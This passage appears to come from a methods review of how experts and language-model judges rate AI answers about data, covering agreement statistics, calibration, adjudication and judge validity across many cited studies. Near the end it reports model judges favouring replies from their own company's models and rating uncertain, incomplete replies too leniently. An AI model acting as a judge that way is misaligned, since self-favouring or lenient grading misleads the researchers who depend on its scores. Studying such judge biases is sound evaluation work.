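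Scoring 23 findings this reliably would take 64 hours, at about two hours per engineer. Even then, the comparison between the systems would depend on only 11 findings from one and 12 from the other. More raters would make the score for each finding more precise but wouldn't make up for the small number of findings.

The engineers' scores may have been close together despite the low agreement. The average score was about 4.2 for both reports, and Manglik and colleagues' standard errors imply that the findings' average usefulness scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. Findings with such similar scores lower the ICC even when raters mostly agree.

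The Insights Generator averaged 4.25 and the simpler system 4.22. The Insights Generator scored higher for depth but lower for correctness, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Manglik and colleagues concluded that the ratings couldn't support a clear claim either way, so they relied on a practical test. They gave 12 other engineers one of the two reports each, and the engineers had 90 minutes to improve the agent's prompts and code. On new spreadsheet tasks, agents improved using the Insights Generator's report passed 57.4%, and those improved using the other report passed 43.2% (p = 0.016). In a similar test on harder professional tasks, with eight engineers per report, the scores were 20.5% with the Insights Generator's report and 18.4% with the other (p = 0.053).

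This is a sensible way to choose between two systems when expert scores don't show which is better. But it measures whether a report is useful, not whether its findings follow from the records. A true finding about a problem nobody can fix would not raise the pass rate, and a false finding might still prompt a helpful change. Everyone using a given system received the same report, so another report from that system might have led to a higher or lower pass rate.

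### Merging labels after the disagreement

Researchers sometimes respond to low agreement by merging the labels that raters confused. Goldsack, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Facts to Insights*, had GPT-4 write reports on 32 earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with analysts. For each call, they compared a report by a single writing agent with one that the writer had revised after feedback from other agents. Three postgraduate finance students looked for five kinds of content in each report, such as key figures and management's expectations, and chose a label for each:

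| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reported and insightful | The information is there, with interpretation that would probably help an investor |
| Reported and reasonable | The information is there, with no interpretation or none that would help much |
| Reported but not useful | The information is wrong or likely to mislead |
| Not reported | The information is missing |

The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of students was 0.171. About 65% of their disagreements were between "insightful" and "reasonable". Treating the two as one label raised kappa to 0.476. Goldsack and colleagues concluded that the low original value was not a problem for their evaluation.

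That conclusion is too generous. One of the paper's main results is that feedback from other agents made reports more insightful, and the merged label removes the distinction this result depends on. Averages over many reports may still be right when individual labels are unreliable, but the 0.476 is not evidence that these averages are. It better supports another result, that reports written with feedback left out fewer kinds of content.

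The students almost never chose "reported but not useful", the only label for errors, so after the merger they were mostly deciding whether information was present or absent. The 0.476 shows moderate agreement about omissions, but it is almost no evidence of whether the students would agree on a misreading or an illogical extrapolation.

One example also shows that raters can agree a report is insightful when the data may not support its explanation. Both reports on Motorola Solutions gave the same four figures. Only one of the three students rated the single writer's version insightful, but all three gave that rating to the version with feedback, which attributed wider profit margins to "enhanced operational rigor and disciplined cost governance". Margins can also widen because a company raises its prices, so the margin figure alone doesn't justify this explanation, although something else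 in the call might.

Other studies of business analysis have found similarly low agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts scored model answers about financial reports, and the scores varied more between experts than between answers. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.158 between pairs of 16 experts who rated models' advice to managers. Rank correlation ignores whether one rater is stricter than another, so the low figure reflects differences in how the experts ranked the advice.

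### When two out of three agree

In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, experts appraised 24 research papers rather than model answers, but they also had to judge what the evidence showed. The papers were about whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice could contribute to human breast cancer. Three experts from a group of seven appraised each paper.

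On multiple-choice questions, at least two of the three experts agreed in 310 of 336 cases, or 92%. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. The researchers considered alpha misleading with so few raters because one different response could change it greatly. They designed their own measures instead.

The 92% figure is weak evidence of close agreement because at least two of three people will often agree by chance. They must agree when a question has only two options. If they choose at random, at least two will agree 78% of the time with three options and 62.5% of the time with four. A stricter measure is the share of pairs of experts who gave the same response. The researchers' summary figures imply that all three experts agreed on between half and three-quarters of the questions, so roughly 64% to 81% of pairs matched.

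The experts contradicted each other outright in only four cases, where one concluded that a paper supported something another thought it refuted. More often, one might call the evidence uncertain while another accepted it. If alpha treated the options as unordered labels, it gave these milder disagreements the same weight as the contradictions.

Agreement also depended on the question. The 26 cases in which all three experts differed were all about whether the sample was adequate, whether the results applied to African populations, or criteria for deciding that a microbe causes cancer. Experts agreed least on questions that let them select several reasons for a judgement. At least two experts gave matching responses in only 19 of 56 cases, and some chose "appropriate methodology" where others chose "inappropriate methodology". The researchers left these questions out of their comparison with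 models.

The experts' written answers differed for another reason. When asked about important features of a study's method or its limitations, they tended to mention different but compatible points. Experts can still agree when such answers overlap little, so one expert's list of expected content is a poor basis for scoring omissions.

### Higher agreement on blood counts

Raters agreed much more closely in Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*. The models received blood counts and clinical notes for 100 patients with blood disorders. For each patient, they were asked to explain the analyser's warnings, list abnormal results, relate them to each other, suggest a diagnosis and recommend what to do next. Two junior and two senior laboratory physicians scored every part from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, accuracy, clarity, relevance, practicality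 and safety.

Ye and colleagues calculated ICCs separately for the junior and senior pairs and described nearly all of them as good or excellent. These ICCs are for the mean of two physicians. Manglik and colleagues used the same type of ICC, so converting both to a single rater allows a fairer comparison:

| Scores | Reported ICC | Raters averaged | ICC for one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
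| Clarity of GPT-5's answers, junior physicians | 0.602 | 2 | 0.43 | 6 |
| Accuracy of Grok 4's answers, senior physicians | 0.782 | 2 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Safety of Grok 4's answers, senior physicians | 0.825 | 2 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Findings about AI agents | 0.60 | 12 | 0.11 | 32 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same reported ICC, but two physicians achieved what took 12 engineers.

### Training, spread or clearer tasks

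The blood-count study differs from the others in several ways at once, so it can't show by itself why agreement was higher. The studies prepared their raters very differently, but most of them had scores or labels concentrated in a narrow range:

| Study | How raters prepared | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Scored five cases and agreed on criteria | Mostly 3 to 5 |
| Beesetty | Read a definition and one example | Native speakers found the failure in about 40% of wrong answers |
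| Manglik and colleagues | Read a description of each score level | Average of about 4.2 |
| Goldsack and colleagues | Read a description of each label | Almost no "reported but not useful" |
| *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts* | Watched a tutorial on the website | Differed by question |
| Ye and colleagues | Trained on 20 reports until kappa reached 0.7 | No 1s and few 2s |

**Training.** The four physicians studied guidelines and example cases, then repeated the exercise with 20 reports until they agreed closely enough. This probably helped, but none of these studies compared the same raters before and after training. The physicians also worked for the same hospital, so they may already have shared habits. Training doesn't guarantee close agreement, either. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who scored conversations for skill in resolving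 conflicts and managing projects reached kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64, despite several rounds of calibration.

An ICC rises when the answers differ more in quality, but the physicians' scores were concentrated at the top of the scale. Even in the worst group, senior physicians' scores for Grok 4's recommendations, only 3.8% were below 3. This counts against a wide spread as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out, because each ICC appears to combine all five tasks. If the physicians consistently scored recommendations lower than lists of abnormal results, that difference would raise the ICC even if they agreed less about the answers within each task.

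The blood counts came with normal ranges, so the physicians could check many statements directly. They also had a list of deductions for each task and were advised to give no more than 3 to any answer with an invented fact or an unjustified inference. These rules probably explain why they agreed about practicality as well as accuracy. Under the same rules, one error could lower several scores at once, so the six ICCs for each model aren't independent evidence of agreement.

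The other studies best support the explanation that clearer tasks raise agreement, because two of them changed the question while keeping much else the same. Fu and colleagues' pathologists agreed more about conclusions than about inferences in the same answers, and Beesetty's inspector agreed much better with people once it had their instructions. Researchers can make a task clearer by better defining the failure they want to measure, as Beesetty did for the inspector, or by narrowing what raters score. Fu and colleagues could have raised agreement by scoring only the conclusions, but they would then have learned less about whether those conclusions followed from the evidence.

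## Why expert raters disagree and what reduces it

Agreement statistics measure how much raters disagree. To find out why, researchers have to compare the raters' comments, watch how their scores change over several rounds, or recheck their labels.

### Different inferences from the same notes

In *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes* (2025), Menezes, Hoffmann and colleagues collected 56 medical notes in English, Spanish and Italian from eight university hospitals. GPT-4 answered 14 questions about each note, such as whether the patient had COVID-19 on admission. Two physicians at each hospital answered the same questions and recorded whether they agreed with GPT-4's answers.

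Both physicians accepted 622 of the 784 answers and both rejected 80. They split on the other 82. At least one physician therefore rejected 162 answers, and in about half of these cases the other physician saw no problem. Menezes and colleagues sorted the 82 splits by comparing what the physicians had written:

| Reason for the split | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physicians drew different inferences | 59 | A note mentioned a "recent COVID-19 infection". One physician inferred that the patient no longer had COVID-19, and the other thought the note left this open. |
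| They gave the same answer but disagreed about whether GPT-4's was good enough | 15 | Both wrote that COVID-19 had caused the patient's low blood oxygen. GPT-4 mentioned both conditions without linking them, and only one physician accepted this. |
| One physician overlooked stated information | 8 | One physician missed a documented history of COVID-19. |

Most of the disagreements were about what the notes implied. Only about a tenth came from oversights, so asking the physicians to read more carefully would not have helped much.

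The physicians disagreed on 59 inferences, some for reasons that had little to do with medicine. Twelve disagreements arose because some physicians distinguished gender from sex and others didn't. Another 11 concerned patients whose ages the hospitals had removed for privacy. Some physicians inferred an age range from clues such as pregnancy or admission to an adult ward. A definition of gender and a rule about indirect clues could have prevented many of these 23 disagreements. Some of the remaining inferences required clinical judgement, including five about whether a patient needed urgent care.

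All 16 physicians had reviewed the questions and edited them for clarity, but they had not tried them out on real notes. Ambiguities like these are easy to miss until two people answer the same question about the same patient.

The physicians could see GPT-4's answers before writing their own, which Menezes and colleagues list as a limitation. If both physicians adopted GPT-4's reading of an ambiguous note, they would have agreed where they otherwise might not have, so the true number of different inferences may be higher than 59.

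Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, also found that unclear material causes more disagreement than hard medical questions. HealthBench is a dataset in which physicians judge whether AI answers meet written criteria. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. However, these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases, and none of the features the researchers tested accounted for it. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on those in between.

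### Different standards

Some raters are stricter than others. This mattered little in HealthBench, where differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in whether they judged a criterion to be met. It mattered much more in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three experts scored AI responses about mental health. Rater A gave a higher score than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%.

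The gap was widest for whether a response set suitable boundaries. Of the 170 responses that Rater A scored 4, Rater C scored 163 (96%) as 2. Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all the responses, so the 96% mostly reflects how rarely Rater C gave any other score. The paper instead presents it as evidence that the two had fundamentally different standards. Including Rater C's scores would lower the average but do little to separate good responses from bad ones.

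The two studies' results may differ because of their scoring forms. A physician deciding whether an answer meets one specific criterion has less room to apply a personal standard than an expert placing a response on a broad scale.

### Length, references and merged criteria

Raters can also score answers on features the rubric doesn't mention. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics score answers from four chatbots over three rounds. Two analysts scored the same answers and then studied the raters' scores and comments. In the first two rounds, raters used a five-point scale for a long list of criteria. In the third, they answered yes/no questions about errors and described any they found.

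The raters tended to favour long answers with many references, even when the references were unreliable or irrelevant. When asked about bus passengers' rights when a trip is delayed, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat, Mistral's chatbot, wrote 386. The analysts thought quality did not rise in proportion to length, but the raters did not always object. Similarly, an answer about the two clinics might score well just because it cites several studies of reminders.

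The raters also merged criteria that the researchers had meant to keep separate. Some judged correctness by how detailed an answer was, or relevance by whether it was consistent. Raters treated "entailment", the criterion closest to validity, as a question about correctness or depth. In the second round, the researchers removed the criteria's names from the form and left only the questions, but raters still confused the criteria.

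Raters' comments can explain disagreements that are hard to understand from scores alone. When three raters judged an answer to a question about how to reach a meeting by public transport, one gave it the lowest score for relevance because it had no train schedule. Another noticed that the timetable and travel costs were missing but gave a middle score, and the third gave the top score without comment. The first two noticed the same omission and disagreed only about how much it mattered.

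All three raters gave the same score to an answer about AI in public schools, but one thought it was out of date, another incomplete and the third off topic. An agreement statistic would count this as perfect agreement.

Oliveira and colleagues also report that standards changed between rounds. Raters sometimes penalised an answer for having few references, and at other times gave good scores to answers whose references were poor or didn't work. This is weak evidence that the raters themselves changed, because the form and the type of question also changed in every round. Most questions also came without data, so raters had to search for sources to check an answer. They may rely less on length and references when they can check an answer against a short table.

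### Unstable omission codes

In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) coded the same 96 answers for omissions twice and got very different results. They had asked each of the three chatbots 32 questions about IgA vasculitis, an inflammation of small blood vessels that can damage children's kidneys.

Two graduate students with paediatric training first coded the answers independently, and a senior physician settled their disagreements. They had no written list of what each answer should contain. While revising the paper, the researchers wrote such a list, with 97 items across the 32 questions, and coded the omissions again. Twelve answers changed from "omission" to "no omission", and 15 changed the other way. Together with the final total of 16 omissions, these changes imply the following table:

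| | Second coding: omission | Second coding: no omission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coding: omission | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| First coding: no omission | 15 | 68 | 83 |
| Total | 16 | 80 | 96 |

Only one answer counted as an omission in both codings, although the totals were similar, at 13 and then 16. Kappa between the two codings was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. The students' scores on the study's general quality scales had ICCs of 0.767 to 0.954, so high agreement about quality did not guarantee that the omission codes would stay the same.

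The 27 changes may reflect the stricter rule and different first coder used in the second coding, as well as inconsistency among human raters. Under the stricter rule, a gap counted only if a caregiver needed the missing information to make a safe decision. OpenAI's Codex assigned the codes, and the researchers then confirmed them. No two people repeated the coding independently. ChatGPT had no omissions in the second coding, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that using a coder from the same company may have introduced bias.

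These omissions also differ from those in analytical answers because the chatbots received no data to report. The researchers judged omissions against clinical guidelines and caregivers' needs. For example, when asked whether early steroid treatment can prevent kidney inflammation, Doubao correctly advised against using steroids for this purpose alone, but the researchers coded an omission because it did not mention the urine tests the child would still need. A rater who has the clinics' table can at least see everything an answer could have left out. They still have to decide which parts matter, so a written list could change their codes too.

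### A mistake that both raters made

Two raters who make the same mistake are counted as agreeing. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" leaves out Geronimo's name. Some models asked which chief the user meant. Under the rubric, these replies were abstentions, but the two raters marked many of them as incorrect.

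Both raters scored the same 120 factual replies, and kappa for correctness was 0.853. Nineteen of these replies only asked for clarification, and both raters marked all 19 incorrect.

Sadi and colleagues found the mistake by checking the labels against the rubric's categories. With help from an AI model, they reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained wording typical of a refusal or a request for clarification. They recoded 247 of them as abstentions, including 238 replies to incomplete questions. After the audit, the models' error rate when they tried to answer incomplete questions was 52.0%. Counting the 238 replies as errors would have raised it to about 68%.

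Raters could easily make the same mistake with analytical answers. If the figure for Clinic B is missing from the records, the answer "These records don't show what happened at Clinic B" is valid, but a rater whose answer key gives the figure might mark it wrong.

### How well the remedies have been tested

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce disagreement, but few studies have measured whether they work:

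| Remedy | Problem it could reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration rounds | Different definitions and standards | Agreement rose in two studies, neither of which had a control group |
| Listing the relevant data before reading the answer | Overlooked data, and being swayed by the answer | Recommended and used, but untested in these studies |
| A separate score for each fault | Merged criteria | High agreement in one study, but no fair comparison with a single score |
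| More raters | Chance oversights | Makes averages more reliable, but individual raters still disagree as much |
| Adjudication | Unsettled labels | Produces a final label but doesn't show that raters agree |

### Calibration

In a calibration round, raters score the same sample, discuss their differences and agree on how to apply the rubric. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, measured agreement before and after such a discussion. Two annotators studied diagrams of how much each part of a prompt had contributed to a model's mistake. They labelled whether the diagrams explained the mistake and, if so, whether the model had given too little weight to relevant words, too much to irrelevant ones, or both. This table shows how often they agreed about mistakes in computer code:

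| What the annotators labelled | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the diagrams explained the mistake | 9 of 19 (47.4%) | 30 of 34 (88.2%) |
| What the model had done wrong | 7 of 12 (58.3%) | 20 of 24 (83.3%) |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap for the second row but not for the first, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the first row's improvement. The 34 later cases were probably new, because 19 and 34 add up to the 53 or so coding mistakes the study analysed. If so, the annotators had learned to apply shared definitions to cases they had not discussed, which is the purpose of calibration.

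No group kept labelling without a discussion, so practice or easier cases could explain some of the gain. The study reports only raw agreement, not kappa, and its annotators were explaining models' mistakes, not judging whether answers followed from data.

In a study by Sadi and colleagues, kappa for how much uncertainty a reply expressed rose even more, from 0.498 to 1.0, after the raters reread the definitions and rescored the same replies. This doesn't show that they would agree on new replies.

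Calibration also fails sometimes. The experts in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* reached only moderate agreement after several rounds. In *The Patients' Voice in Clostridioides difficile Infection*, two physicians coded the themes in patients' accounts of an intestinal infection, held a calibration session and then separately recoded seven of the accounts. The lead investigator settled 28 disagreements, an average of four per account.

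It makes sense for raters to calibrate on answers that won't appear in the main study. The reviewers in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* practised distinguishing incomplete answers from unsafe ones on 25 answers to pilot questions, so they hadn't already discussed the answers they later scored.

### Listing the data first

Raters can note what matters in the data before they read an answer. The clinicians in Healey and colleagues' study did this, but the physicians in Menezes and colleagues' study did not. Researchers can also give raters a list of these points. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, five dental clinicians received a checklist for each question before they scored any answers.

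None of these studies compared raters who had a list of the data with raters who didn't. The closest evidence comes from Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, in which scientists reported more invented citations when they had a list of possible errors, but a list of errors is different from a list of data. Researchers could easily run a direct test by planting omissions in an answer, randomly assigning raters to list the data before or after reading the answer, and counting how many omissions each group found.

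### Separate scores

In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, evaluators scored specific faults separately and agreed about safety-critical omissions in all 120 answers and about completeness in 94.2%. The researchers caution that the criteria left little room for judgement and that some scores hardly varied. The evaluators had also agreed closely on a single overall score, with ICCs above 0.9 for their averaged ratings, so the study doesn't show that separate scores improved agreement.

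Listing criteria separately on a form is not enough by itself, because the raters in *Plausibility as Failure* had separate criteria and merged them anyway. After reviewing 71 healthcare studies, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) recommend in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* breaking broad criteria into specific items and defining every score level with examples. Some of the studies reported that raters interpreted criteria differently or struggled to tell neighbouring scores apart. The review did not test the recommendation, but Beesetty's experiment supports it, because clearer instructions brought a model's labels much closer to people's.

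### More raters

Small panels are common. Of the 71 studies in the review by Yang, Ko and Woo, 22 used one or two raters, 25 used three to five and 21 used six or more. The review did not sort the other three by panel size because they did not fully report who their raters were. In a small panel, one unusually strict or careless rater can change the result.

How much extra raters help depends on how researchers combine their judgements. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of overlooking that an answer about Clinic A omits the evening hours. If three raters work independently and the majority decides, the omission goes unrecorded when at least two of them overlook it:

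3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

The chance of missing the omission falls only from 30% to 22%. If researchers instead investigate every omission that any rater reports, they miss it only when all three raters miss it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. This produces more false alarms, so someone has to check each report against the data.

Extra raters don't help when everyone misunderstands the rubric in the same way. If the two raters in Sadi and colleagues' study had taught the rubric to a third, that rater would probably also have marked the requests for clarification as incorrect.

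### Adjudication and discussion

When raters disagree, a third person can choose the final label, or the raters can discuss the case until they agree. Either method produces one label per answer, but that label doesn't show how close the decision was. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three sets of human ratings and found that, for every criterion, raters lacked high consensus on more than a third of the items. Researchers should therefore publish each rater's original labels alongside the final ones.

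Researchers can also repeat the analysis with each rater's labels. Sadi and colleagues, who kept no record of adjudication, did this and found that the error rate for incomplete questions was 52.0% with the first rater's labels and 50.7% with the second's. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, because both raters labeled just 120 of the 1,420 factual replies.

Agreement after a discussion can't show that two people would reach the same judgement separately. An accident in the study of medical notes illustrates the difference. Because of a miscommunication, the two physicians in Singapore compared their responses before submitting them. Menezes and colleagues report the results with and without this hospital, and subtracting one set from the other gives the figures for Singapore:

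| | Answers | Physicians split | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 98 | 0 | 0% |
| The other seven hospitals | 686 | 82 | 12% |

If the physicians in Singapore had disagreed as often as those at the other hospitals, they would have split on about 12 answers. They may have corrected real oversights when they discussed their scores, or one may have deferred to the other. Their notes may also have been easier. The final labels don't show which of these explanations apply, so researchers should calculate agreement from the scores raters give before they talk.

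## Language models as raters compared with experts

Experts are expensive and often have time to grade only a sample, so many researchers use a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers. Before relying on the judge's scores, they need to know how closely the scores match those of experts and which faults the judge misses.

### Setting up and checking a model judge

A model judge usually receives the input data, the answer, a rubric, and an instruction to return a score with a reason. For the two clinics, the prompt would contain the manager's question, her table, the answer "Missed appointments fell at Clinic A, so reminders worked", and definitions of the four faults. A good judge would label this answer an illogical extrapolation and mention the evening hours. The judge's stated reason helps researchers see whether it found the real fault or marked the answer down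 for something else.

*A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 260 answers about business data from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, relevance, completeness, actionability and language quality. It also compared each answer's claims with the raw results of the database queries. As a check, three experts scored 100 of the answers with the same rubric.

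Experts' scores are a better test of a judge if the experts can't see the judge's scores. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, annotators rechecked 450 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had failed half of these answers, so the sample contained plenty of faulty ones. The annotators agreed with 419 of the verdicts (kappa 0.86). They considered 22 of the passed answers wrong and 9 of the failed answers right.

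This is a good result, but the task was easier than judging an open-ended analysis. The annotators could see the right answer and followed the judge's instructions, so they mostly had to compare two answers. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a review of systems that find insights in tables, cites a consistency of only 67% between experts and model judges when users needed more than a simple description.

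### Why an average of experts flatters the judge

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 managers scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice on ten business scenarios. Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average scores, while pairs of managers had an average correlation of 0.158. Claude therefore seems to represent expert opinion far better than any one expert does.

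However, these figures compare each manager with one other person but the judge with an average, which is easier to match because individual errors partly cancel out. If pairs of managers have an average correlation of r, one manager's expected correlation with the average of k others is roughly

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, this is about 0.34. The same reasoning gives the judge a correlation of about 0.33 with a typical manager:

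| | With one manager | With the managers' average |
|---|---|---|
| A typical manager | 0.158 | About 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 0.33 | 0.715 |

The calculation is approximate because it treats rank correlations as ordinary correlations and assumes that the managers' scores vary equally. It suggests that, in a fair comparison, the judge did about twice as well as a typical manager, not four or five times as well. This advantage is still substantial, but ten scenarios are too few to measure it precisely.

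The judge's scores correlated most strongly with the managers' average on the quality of the justification (0.915) and on whether the advice respected the stated constraints (0.898). For actionability, the correlation was 0.530 and not statistically significant, partly because almost all the scores were high.

The judge was also stricter than the managers, with an average score of 3.53 against their 4.58. Only 57.5% of its scores were within one point of the managers' average, so researchers could use it to rank answers but not to apply a pass mark that managers had chosen.

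*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a fairer method. It averages the judge's kappa with each person and compares the result with the average kappa between people, which was 0.801. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with labels combined from five experts. For the score it calls validity, kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge's kappa was 0.82, so even against the combined labels it only matched the pair of experts who agreed least.

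### Checking evidence in steps

*ClickSight* (Radmehr, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge answers about clickstreams, which are logs of what students do in educational software. One log came from a pharmacy simulation and another from a chemistry simulation, where a good strategy is to change one variable at a time. GPT-5 interpreted how well students had followed such strategies, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each interpretation was complete, correct, justified and comprehensible.

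To judge correctness, GPT-5-mini compared the interpretation with a label that a rule-based program had derived from the log. It judged justification, the criterion closest to validity, in three steps:

1. Check that the actions cited as evidence appear in the log.
2. Identify how well the interpretation says the student followed the strategy.
3. Check that the evidence meets the experts' requirements for that conclusion.

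Two learning-science experts rated 30 interpretations independently. The judge's kappa in this table is the average of its kappas with each expert, so the comparison doesn't have the problem of the managers' average:

| Simulation | Criterion | Between experts | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Correctness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pharmacy | Justification | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Chemistry | Correctness | 0.98 | 0.95 |
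| Chemistry | Justification | 0.90 | 0.95 |

These are among the best results for a model judge on answers about data, and the detailed requirements probably helped. But Radmehr and colleagues used the same 30 interpretations to calibrate the judge and to check it, so agreement on new ones may be lower. The kappas for completeness and comprehensibility were all 1.00, but GPT-5's interpretations later received perfect scores on both criteria for all 365 students, so the 30 probably contained no failures for the judge to detect.

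The three steps also don't guarantee that the judge will notice missing evidence. Radmehr and colleagues found interpretations that supported a wrong conclusion with actions the student had really taken. They warn that an interpretation can cite real evidence but omit actions that would change the conclusion.

### Literal wording and sound inference

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found that a language model judge could penalise good interpretations. They had five models interpret 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers, stating in one sentence what the speaker meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, judged the interpretations through Amazon's Bedrock service. Three trained people also rated a sample of 60 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with access to the full transcript. The reliability of the human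 ratings, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was about 0.5 for one person and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three.

The table shows some of the largest differences between the people's average rating and the judge's score, both on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Words in the interview | Model's interpretation | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 (faithfulness) |
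| "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | The system's unreliability was frustrating | 4.22 | 2.00 (faithfulness) |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes extensive experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 (faithfulness) |
| "So we're talking about a PD that" | The interviewee discusses professional development | 2.44 | 5.00 (correctness) |

The judge marked down the first interpretation because the speaker had not explicitly mentioned astonishment, but "oh my god" is good evidence of it. Han and colleagues conclude that the judge rewarded interpretations that stayed close to the literal words and penalised inferences that people considered accurate. Human raters also disagree about which inferences are permissible.

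Part of the difference comes from the instructions. Amazon defines faithfulness as staying within the supplied context and adding no unsupported information, while the human rubric rewarded meaning "beyond the literal text". People using Amazon's definition might also have scored the first two interpretations lower.

But literalism doesn't explain the third case. The quoted words don't show that the speaker has extensive experience, so a strict judge should have objected. The judge may have accepted the interpretation because it was on the same topic as the excerpt.

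The averages for the five models suggest a similar problem. People gave Llama 4 Scout the joint lowest score for accuracy, 3.25, but the judge gave it 4.82 for faithfulness and 4.96 for correctness. Across the models, the judge's faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with people's ratings of accuracy and 0.90 with their ratings of coherence. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the faithfulness scores might mostly reflect coherence rather than accuracy.

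Han and colleagues suggest using a judge to eliminate weak models before people compare the rest. Both the judge and the people ranked Command R+ and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the bottom two. However, Gemini's answers often broke off mid-sentence, which is an easy fault to notice.

### Four judges, two clinicians and missing information

A model judge can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and had four models reply to each. A good reply would acknowledge that information was missing, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. A confident reply would often be an illogical extrapolation, because the remaining text might not support it.

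The same four models judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, rated 50 of them without knowing which model had written each reply or how the judges had voted. The table shows how many of the 50 each rater considered appropriate:

| Rater | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
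| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

How lenient the judges seem depends on which clinician they are compared with. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was significantly more lenient than the other. The two clinicians differed by 18 percentage points, more than the gap between the more lenient one and any judge. Three of the four judges were significantly more lenient than the majority view of the three physicians.

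All four judges approved 31 replies, of which the stricter clinician rejected 8 and the more lenient clinician rejected 5. All four judges rejected 6 replies, and both clinicians rejected those too. Unanimous rejection was therefore more reliable than unanimous approval, although 6 replies is a very small sample.

The language model judges' agreement couldn't settle who was right, because they may have shared a weakness, as human raters can. Comparing their ratings with the clinicians' can show that the two groups differ, but the clinicians also disagreed with each other about 13 of the 50 replies (kappa 0.47). To settle those disagreements, someone would have to explain what information was missing and why the reply needed it.

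Combining the judges' votes didn't remove the problem either. Counting a reply as appropriate only when all four judges approved it gave a kappa of 0.56 with the stricter clinician, compared with 0.26 for GPT-5.5 alone. But with the more lenient clinician, the unanimous rule gave 0.38, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.5 alone. A strict rule may look more accurate just because the reference rater is strict.

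Some of the altered conversations were also poor tests. Afrasyab examined the 33 conversations behind the 50 replies and found that 14 were still answerable after the cut. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, for which uncertainty wasn't the right response. When he kept only clinical cases with relevant information missing, the average gap between the judges and the physicians' majority view grew from 21 to 29 percentage points, so the poor tests don't explain the judges' leniency. He selected the clinical cases himself, and another physician might choose different ones.

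The choice of judge also affected comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 rated 86% of its own replies appropriate, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of them. Some of this gap reflects GPT-5.5's general leniency. After adjustment for that, its apparent preference for its own replies was about 10 percentage points and not statistically significant. Across all four models, however, judges showed a significant tendency to favour replies from their own company's models (p = 0.04). GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge and third when the full panel judged.

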